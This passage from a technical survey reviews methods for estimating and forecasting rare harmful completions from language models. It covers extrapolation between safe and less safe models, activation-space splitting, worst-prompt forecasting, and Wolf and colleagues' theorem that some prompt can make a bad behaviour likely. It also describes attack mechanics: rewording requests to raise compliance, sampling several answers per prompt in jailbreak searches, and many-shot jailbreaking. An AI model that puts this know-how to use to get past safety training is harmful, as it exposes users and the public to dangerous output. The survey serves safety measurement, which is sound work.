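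The two-outcome model shows why this could work. Blending the two models' logits changes the gap $m$ between refusal and compliance linearly, say from −3 in the less safe model to 13.8 in the original. When the harmful probability is small, its logarithm is almost exactly $-m$, so it also changes almost linearly.

| $\alpha$ | Logit gap | Harmful probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 41% |
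| 0.3 | 2.0 | 11.5% |
| 0.4 | 3.7 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A line through the logarithms at 0.3 and 0.4 predicts 1.8 in a million at $\alpha = 1$. That is close for a prediction from two points that a few hundred draws could measure. It is slightly too high because the curve is still flattening towards 100% at these rates, which is also why the method leaves out points with compliance above 50%.

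Extrapolating this far magnifies sampling errors. If chance halved the measured rate at $\alpha = 0.4$, the prediction would fall by a factor of 128. Using more points reduces the problem, and the published version measures compliance at steps of 0.05.

A test of logit path extrapolation used Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with the internal direction associated with refusal removed. The test covered the requests, out of 200 from HarmBench, that the original model never complied with in 100 attempts, and split them by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts. Logit path extrapolation separated the two groups better than importance sampling did, and as well as naive sampling did with up to 30 times as many draws.

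The score measures only how well the estimates rank the requests, so it would not have changed if every estimate had been 100 times too high. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to finding the riskier requests, and the test doesn't show how accurate the probabilities are. The test also used a basic importance-sampling baseline, which drew every answer from the fully altered model without the mixing and early handover that Angell and colleagues tuned.

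The method stops adding points at the first value of $\alpha$ with no compliant answers, which probably pushes estimates up. If the true rate at some point is one in 300, a tester who draws 100 answers will either record at least 1%, three times the true rate, or leave the point out.

#### When the line bends

The straight line is an empirical pattern, and it can fail when the original model and the less safe model give different harmful answers. In the earlier example with harms A and B, the less safe model often produces A but hardly ever B, although the original model is ten times as likely to produce B as A.

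If each harm's log-odds against refusal follow a straight line, A is more common until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.87. At that point each has a probability of about six in a million, far too low to detect with a few hundred draws. Every measurable point therefore reflects A, and a line fitted to those points gives an estimate of one in a million when the true total is 11 in a million. The estimate is wrong by the same factor as in importance sampling, and the fit would look just as good.

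### The probability that a random prompt yields one token

Wu and Hilton's estimators address the input tail, where the event is a single target token and is rare because few randomly drawn prompts produce it. *Low probability estimation in language models*, a summary of the work, shows that some of their prompt distributions produce nearly meaningless strings of words. The setting is far from real use, but it allowed them to establish the true probabilities by running about four billion prompts from each distribution. Some doubt remains at the lower end, because a token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times.

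Two of their estimators use importance sampling on the prompts:

- Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) treats each position in the prompt separately and uses gradients to find which tokens there would favour the target.
- Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) revises whole prompts in a Markov chain that favours those with a high score for the target token.

Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) works on the model's activations instead. It splits the vector from which the model computes its final logits into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It then pairs every part with every remainder, so 1,000 prompts yield a million synthetic vectors. Suppose the target token gets the highest logit only when both parts are unusual, each with a probability of one in 1,000. A sample of 1,000 prompts would probably contain one of each, but in different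 prompts, and the pairing would combine them in a single synthetic vector.

The pairing is valid only if the two parts are independent. QLD rescales the activations to remove correlations, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If the unusual values rarely occur together in real prompts, the estimate is too high.

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling and activation methods both beat naive sampling, and that importance sampling tended to do better. They remained interested in activation methods because these might lead to new ways of making rare outputs rarer. Using importance sampling for that purpose would mostly reproduce adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train on them.

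#### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied multilevel splitting to the same problem. Changing a prompt means swapping whole tokens, while activations can change by small amounts. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so it needs no judge. The event occurs when the score is above zero.

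GA-AMLS raises the threshold in steps and makes small random changes to the surviving activations, rejecting any change that puts them below the current threshold. A gradient steers the activations towards values typical of the prompt distribution, meaning values that are likely under a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to real activations. The estimate is therefore only as accurate as the fitted distribution is in its far tail, where there are few data.

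Parulekar and Liu tested models of one, two and four layers on tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. ITGIS and MHIS often found no prompt that produced the rarest tokens, so their estimates were zero. QLD avoided zeros but usually gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS was the most accurate on average, though its errors varied more from token to token. It badly underestimated the probabilities of some tokens, which they traced to a poor fit in the tails.

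These zeros seem to conflict with Wu and Hilton's preference for importance sampling, but differences in scoring may partly explain this. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula that was fitted to known true values and replaces zeros with positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates because a tester in practice would have no true values to fit the formula to.

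Splitting can also be used on models that reveal only their text, by searching over prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) represents prompts as points in a continuous space and moves a population of them through increasingly severe events. The method produces an estimate for a stated distribution of prompts, along with example prompts and responses at each level of severity.

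### When underestimates cost more

Parulekar and Liu's most useful finding is that the best estimator depends on how heavily the score punishes underestimates. Wu and Hilton had used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability $q$ and an estimate $\hat q$, it is

$$\frac{q}{\hat q} - \log\frac{q}{\hat q} - 1$$

The table compares it with the symmetric loss $2\sqrt{m} + 2/\sqrt{m} - 4$, where $m = \hat q / q$. This loss belongs to the family that Parulekar and Liu propose.

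| Estimate | Symmetric loss | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |

Both losses are infinite when the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu add a small constant inside their loss to keep it finite, so they can rank methods that sometimes return zero.

Suppose one estimator is ten times too low half the time and ten times too high the other half, while another is always 20 times too high. The first has the lower symmetric loss (3.0 against 5.4), but the second has the lower Itakura–Saito loss (2.0 against 4.1). The real comparison was similar. Under the symmetric loss, GA-AMLS beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model, but QLD did better when the loss penalized underestimates more heavily.

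Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors checking for catastrophic risks might reasonably prefer an estimator that usually overestimates, while a team that has to investigate every alarm might prefer one with less bias. But if an estimator rates every model as dangerous, it can't help even the auditors choose between models.

The table compares the estimators by what they require and how they tend to go wrong. The last three solve the single-token problem, so the much smaller probabilities they reach do not show that they would work on harmful answers.

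| Estimator | Access needed | Smallest probability tested | Typical direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted SMC | Token probabilities and a trained twist | About 1 in 80,000 | Too low on Llama-3.1-8B |
| Weighted ensemble | Ability to continue partial answers; activations for the best versions | About 1 in 80,000 | No consistent direction |
| Markov chains with MBAR | Ability to continue partial answers | Below 1 in 4 million, without an independent check | Unknown in the far tail |
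| Logit path extrapolation | Logits of the model and of a less safe version | About 1 in 100,000, for ranking only | Too low if the less safe version lacks the main kind of harm |
| ITGIS and MHIS | Model weights and exact prompt probabilities | 1 in a billion | Too low, often zero |
| QLD | Activations and output weights | 1 in a billion | Too high |
| GA-AMLS | Activations and output weights | 1 in a billion | Small on average, with some severe underestimates |

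## How does risk on single prompts add up in deployment?

A small share of prompts often accounts for most of the risk, and a test on a few hundred prompts can miss all of them. Researchers have used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among up to 90,000, often to within a factor of ten. The forecasts can be far too low when deployment includes a kind of prompt that the test set lacks.

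### A few prompts can carry the average

Suppose 1% of prompts each have a one in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful completion, and the rest have almost none. The average risk is one in 100,000, so a service with a million queries a day would produce about ten harmful completions a day, nearly all from the risky 1%. A test of 100 random prompts has a 37% chance of including no risky prompts, and its estimate of the average risk would then be near zero even if it measured the risk of each tested prompt perfectly. Another 37% of such tests would include exactly one risky prompt and get the average right, while the remaining 26% would include two or more and overestimate it at least twofold.

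More draws per prompt can't fix a poor selection of prompts. The table shows four ways to spend 100,000 completions on this model.

| Prompts | Draws per prompt | Chance of at least one harmful completion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |

Spreading the draws across many prompts gives the best chance of seeing harm. But one harmful answer from a prompt sampled once doesn't show whether that prompt fails every time or once in 1,000 attempts. Estimating how risk varies between prompts takes many prompts and a good estimate for each, which is the main reason to use the estimators described earlier that need less compute.

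### Rewording a request

Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change its query risk by several orders of magnitude. They asked xAI's Grok-3 to reword each of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT in 25 ways, without trying to bypass safety training. Grok-3 refused four requests related to biosecurity. For the other 309, they estimated the query risk of every version by importance sampling.

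The table gives their estimates for two requests picked at random, with the riskiest of the 25 rewrites for each model.

| Model | Request | Original wording | Riskiest rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | First | 1 in 200 billion | 0.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First | 1 in 7 million | 0.14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | First | 0 | 14% |
| Phi-4 | Second | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Second | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
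| Qwen2.5-7B | Second | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

Taking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, and the lowest figures may be too low for the reasons given earlier. But naive sampling confirmed the effect. In the earlier test with 100 draws for each of 100 requests, replacing the original wording with the riskiest rewrite raised the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer from 11% to 61% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% on Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% on Qwen2.5-7B.

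Some rewrites also changed the request slightly. In one published example, the original is about a physical assault and the rewrite is only about a confrontation. A model may reasonably answer a milder request more often, so not all of the variation comes from wording.

These differences matter when someone tries repeatedly. On Phi-4, sending the second request 26 times in its original wording would give about a 0.002% chance of getting a harmful answer, compared with at least 19% for sending the original and each rewrite once. Angell and colleagues suggest that jailbreak searches, which often draw one answer per prompt, could succeed with fewer prompts by drawing several answers from each.

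### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

If a service will receive 100,000 prompts, its riskiest prompt is probably one that a test of 1,000 never included. Jones and colleagues estimate its risk by measuring how quickly risk rises among the most dangerous test prompts and extending the trend. They first convert each query risk $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with the risk and spreads out both very small probabilities and those close to 1. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

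$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The slope $a$ is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst risk among $n$ prompts, they use the line to find the score that a share $1/n$ of prompts is expected to reach, then convert that score back into a probability.

In a simplified example, one test prompt in 100 has a risk of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least one in 10,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduces $-\log p$ by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in prompts reduces it by another third.

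| One prompt in | $-\log p$ | Risk of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions. One of them, the Gumbel family, has this straight tail. Jones and colleagues justify choosing Gumbel by analogy to the scaling laws for model training and by the fit to their data, but they do not prove that query risks must behave this way.

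#### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts about each, and Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both.

They forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest risk of any single prompt. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when every prompt gets one answer. Their baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table converts their average errors on a logarithmic scale into factors.

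| Quantity | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50-fold | 240-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 20-fold | 330-fold |

The forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time. If that figure and the 50-fold average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a typical factor of more than 2,000. Larger test sets improved accuracy, with 86% of forecasts falling within a factor of ten when 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. The method underestimated the worst risk 34% of the time, against 72% for the baseline, so it erred on the cautious side more often.

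The aggregate risk could be high even if no single prompt is high-risk, and a forecast of the worst prompt's risk alone would not show this.

Most of these results use a proxy for harm. To avoid repeated sampling, Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word within it. A model could be unlikely to produce that sentence and still give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 or 500 full answers per prompt and looked for the key word anywhere in the text. The typical error for the worst prompt was only about 1.5-fold, but the risks in this test were much higher, which limits how far a forecast can be too low. A forecast of 30%, for example, can be too low by a factor of at most about three, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

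The forecasts also assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Historical queries may represent ordinary use well, but attackers change their prompts in response to the model. The forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, while a large service receives billions of queries a day.

#### Prompts missing from the test

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's answer began with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

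They separate the error into three main parts. The first is noise from the random choice of test prompts, which tends to make a forecast from ten points too high even if the true tail is straight. This could explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The second is a curve in the tail, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third is a rare, risky kind of prompt that appears in deployment but not in the test, which always makes the forecast too low.

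The example with a risky 1% shows the third problem. In 37% of tests with 100 prompts, all ten points on the line would come from the safe 99%. The line could fit those points perfectly and still give no information about the risky 1%. A better formula wouldn't help, because the test prompts don't contain that information.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore proposed changing the model instead of the forecast. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, and used the forecast's error as the training loss. The model could become more predictable by becoming worse, so they mostly blocked updates that would raise a risk score.

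They tested this on a game in which Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, while training that only minimised the risk reduced the error less than sixfold. Both methods lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that changed the model as little as possible reduced the squared error about threefold.

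This approach needs a deployment-sized set of prompts for training, so it still requires knowing what risky prompts look like. The risk score in these language-model experiments covered only the first token of the answer, but a separate check of longer answers in the password game found no leaks after training.

#### Predicting 70% of the prompts from 30%

Angell and colleagues used their rewrites for a simpler prediction based on estimates of actual harm. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to a test set and treated the rest as unseen deployment prompts. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test prompts with a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

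$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If 2% of the test prompts have a risk above 10%, a set of 100 new prompts has an 87% chance of including at least one such prompt. The predictions closely matched the results for the unseen 70% across a range of thresholds.

This was an easier task than the forecasts by Jones and colleagues. The split was made between rewrites, not between requests, so almost every request must have had versions on both sides, and the new prompts covered familiar subjects. The method also uses the measured shares directly, without extrapolating, so it assigns zero probability to any risk higher than the highest in the test set. The result shows that query-risk estimates carry over to similar prompts, but not how well they predict new kinds of request or much larger deployments.

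### Rare failures in models behind an interface

RareTrap, from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026), is the splitting method mentioned earlier that needs only a model's answers. Each prompt starts as 200 random numbers, which a fixed formula turns into 40 tokens using the token vectors of a separate, openly available model. Small changes to the numbers produce new prompts, so the method can search near the prompts that drew the most extreme responses.

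The tests measured excessive length and repetition, not harmful content. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the event was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The method set the threshold at 878, then 1,719, then 8,118 tokens, each time keeping the top tenth of the prompts. Of the last group, 33.5% reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate from 3,700 queries is therefore $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or about one in 3,000. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimate was 1.3%.

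These probabilities describe artificial strings of tokens that people would hardly ever send. Replacing the model that supplies the token vectors changed the distribution of prompts, which changed some estimates by a factor of nearly 100. The paper therefore warns against reading the estimates as rates in deployment. They are useful for comparing models on the same set of artificial prompts.

Four comparisons with direct sampling gave consistent results, but only for fairly common events. To measure harmful content, RareTrap would need a graded score, as other splitting methods do, and a distribution of prompts that resembles real requests. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the estimate describes the model and its filter together.

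### Can some prompt always bring out the harm?

Forecasts of the worst prompt in ordinary traffic don't account for someone who deliberately searches for a worse one. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, if a model gives a behaviour a nonzero probability, some prompt can make that behaviour likely. In their framework, called behaviour expectation bounds, they score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for a given behaviour and study the model's average score after a prompt.

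The central assumption is that the model is a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before the model has read any prompt. After a prompt $s$, Bayes' rule gives the odds of the bad component against the good one:

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A prompt that $P_-$ would be much more likely to write than $P_+$ therefore shifts the model towards bad behaviour. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two components remain distinguishable, so that each sentence written by $P_-$ adds at least $\beta$ nats, on average, to the logarithm of these odds. They also assume that the average score of $P_-$ stays at or below some negative number $\gamma$ whatever the prompt. Then there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$,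 with a length in sentences of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The table gives this length for $\epsilon = 0.1$, rounded up to whole sentences.

| Weight of the bad component, $\alpha$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 in a trillion | 32 | 7 | 2 |

#### What this implies for training

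If training makes the bad component rarer without removing it, the required prompt gets longer only in proportion to the logarithm of the reduction. If SFT cut $\alpha$ from one in 1,000 to one in a million, which took about 1,000 times as much training in the two-outcome model, an attacker with $\beta = 5$ would need just 1.4 more sentences. Gradient ascent would lower $\alpha$ much faster, since the decline is exponential, but $\alpha$ would still not reach zero.

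Other defences also increase the length of the attack needed. Choosing the best-behaved of $n$ answers adds $\log(n)/\beta$ sentences, which is again only 1.4 for $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 5$. If a fixed opening prompt encourages good behaviour, the attack must be roughly proportional in length to that prompt. In a conversation, the attacker must write more to overcome the model's own well-behaved replies.

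Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training could even make an attack shorter by making the bad component easier to distinguish. They estimated that $\beta$ was about five times higher for a Llama 2 chat model than for its pretrained version. If safety training doubled $\log(1/\alpha)$ but raised $\beta$ fivefold, the main term in the attack's length would shrink by 60%.

#### How far it applies to real models

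A model can have a nonzero probability of harmful output that no prompt can raise. For example, a model that ignores its prompt might write a harmful sentence with a probability of one in a million each time. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it has no component that stays bad from sentence to sentence. Any distribution can be split into two parts, so the mixture formula alone assumes little. The theorem depends mostly on the requirement that the bad part persist and remain distinguishable from the other part.

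Nobody can extract such components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used it in place of $P_-$. Prompts generated by this copy shifted the original chat model's behaviour after about three sentences, close to the length estimated from the fitted values. An opening prompt that encouraged good behaviour delayed the shift by about one sentence. They tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. Results may differ for dangerous technical instructions, because these can depend on accuracy over a long answer and the framework scores only the next sentence.

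The theorem concerns which prompts exist, not how often people send them, so a model could meet every assumption and still have a tiny average risk in ordinary traffic. The theorem also covers only the model's own probabilities, so a separate filter could still block harmful completions.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested a similar mixture more directly in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. If the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million and each example is ten times more likely under it than under the good one, the two components become about equally likely after six examples. With a starting weight of one in a trillion, this takes only 12 examples.

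Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial text from five sources, then ran SFT on text from just one of them, an example of positive-only fine-tuning. Modest amounts of SFT mostly lowered the prior probability of the other four sources and left intact what the models had learned about them, so examples in the prompt could make those sources likely again. More SFT could suppress this recovery, but larger models needed more training. DPO had similar effects, except that it also changed the probabilities the models assigned to text from the favoured source.

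They then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that safety training had reduced the starting weight of harmful behaviour but not how readily the model picked it up from examples. This agrees with the theorem, in which harmful behaviour remains available after training. The evidence for an actual mixture inside the model is weaker, because other formulas fitted the data from the small models about as well. Before fine-tuning, the Bayesian formula was the best at predicting the effect of many examples from the effect of a few, but after SFT a logistic curve fitted slightly better.
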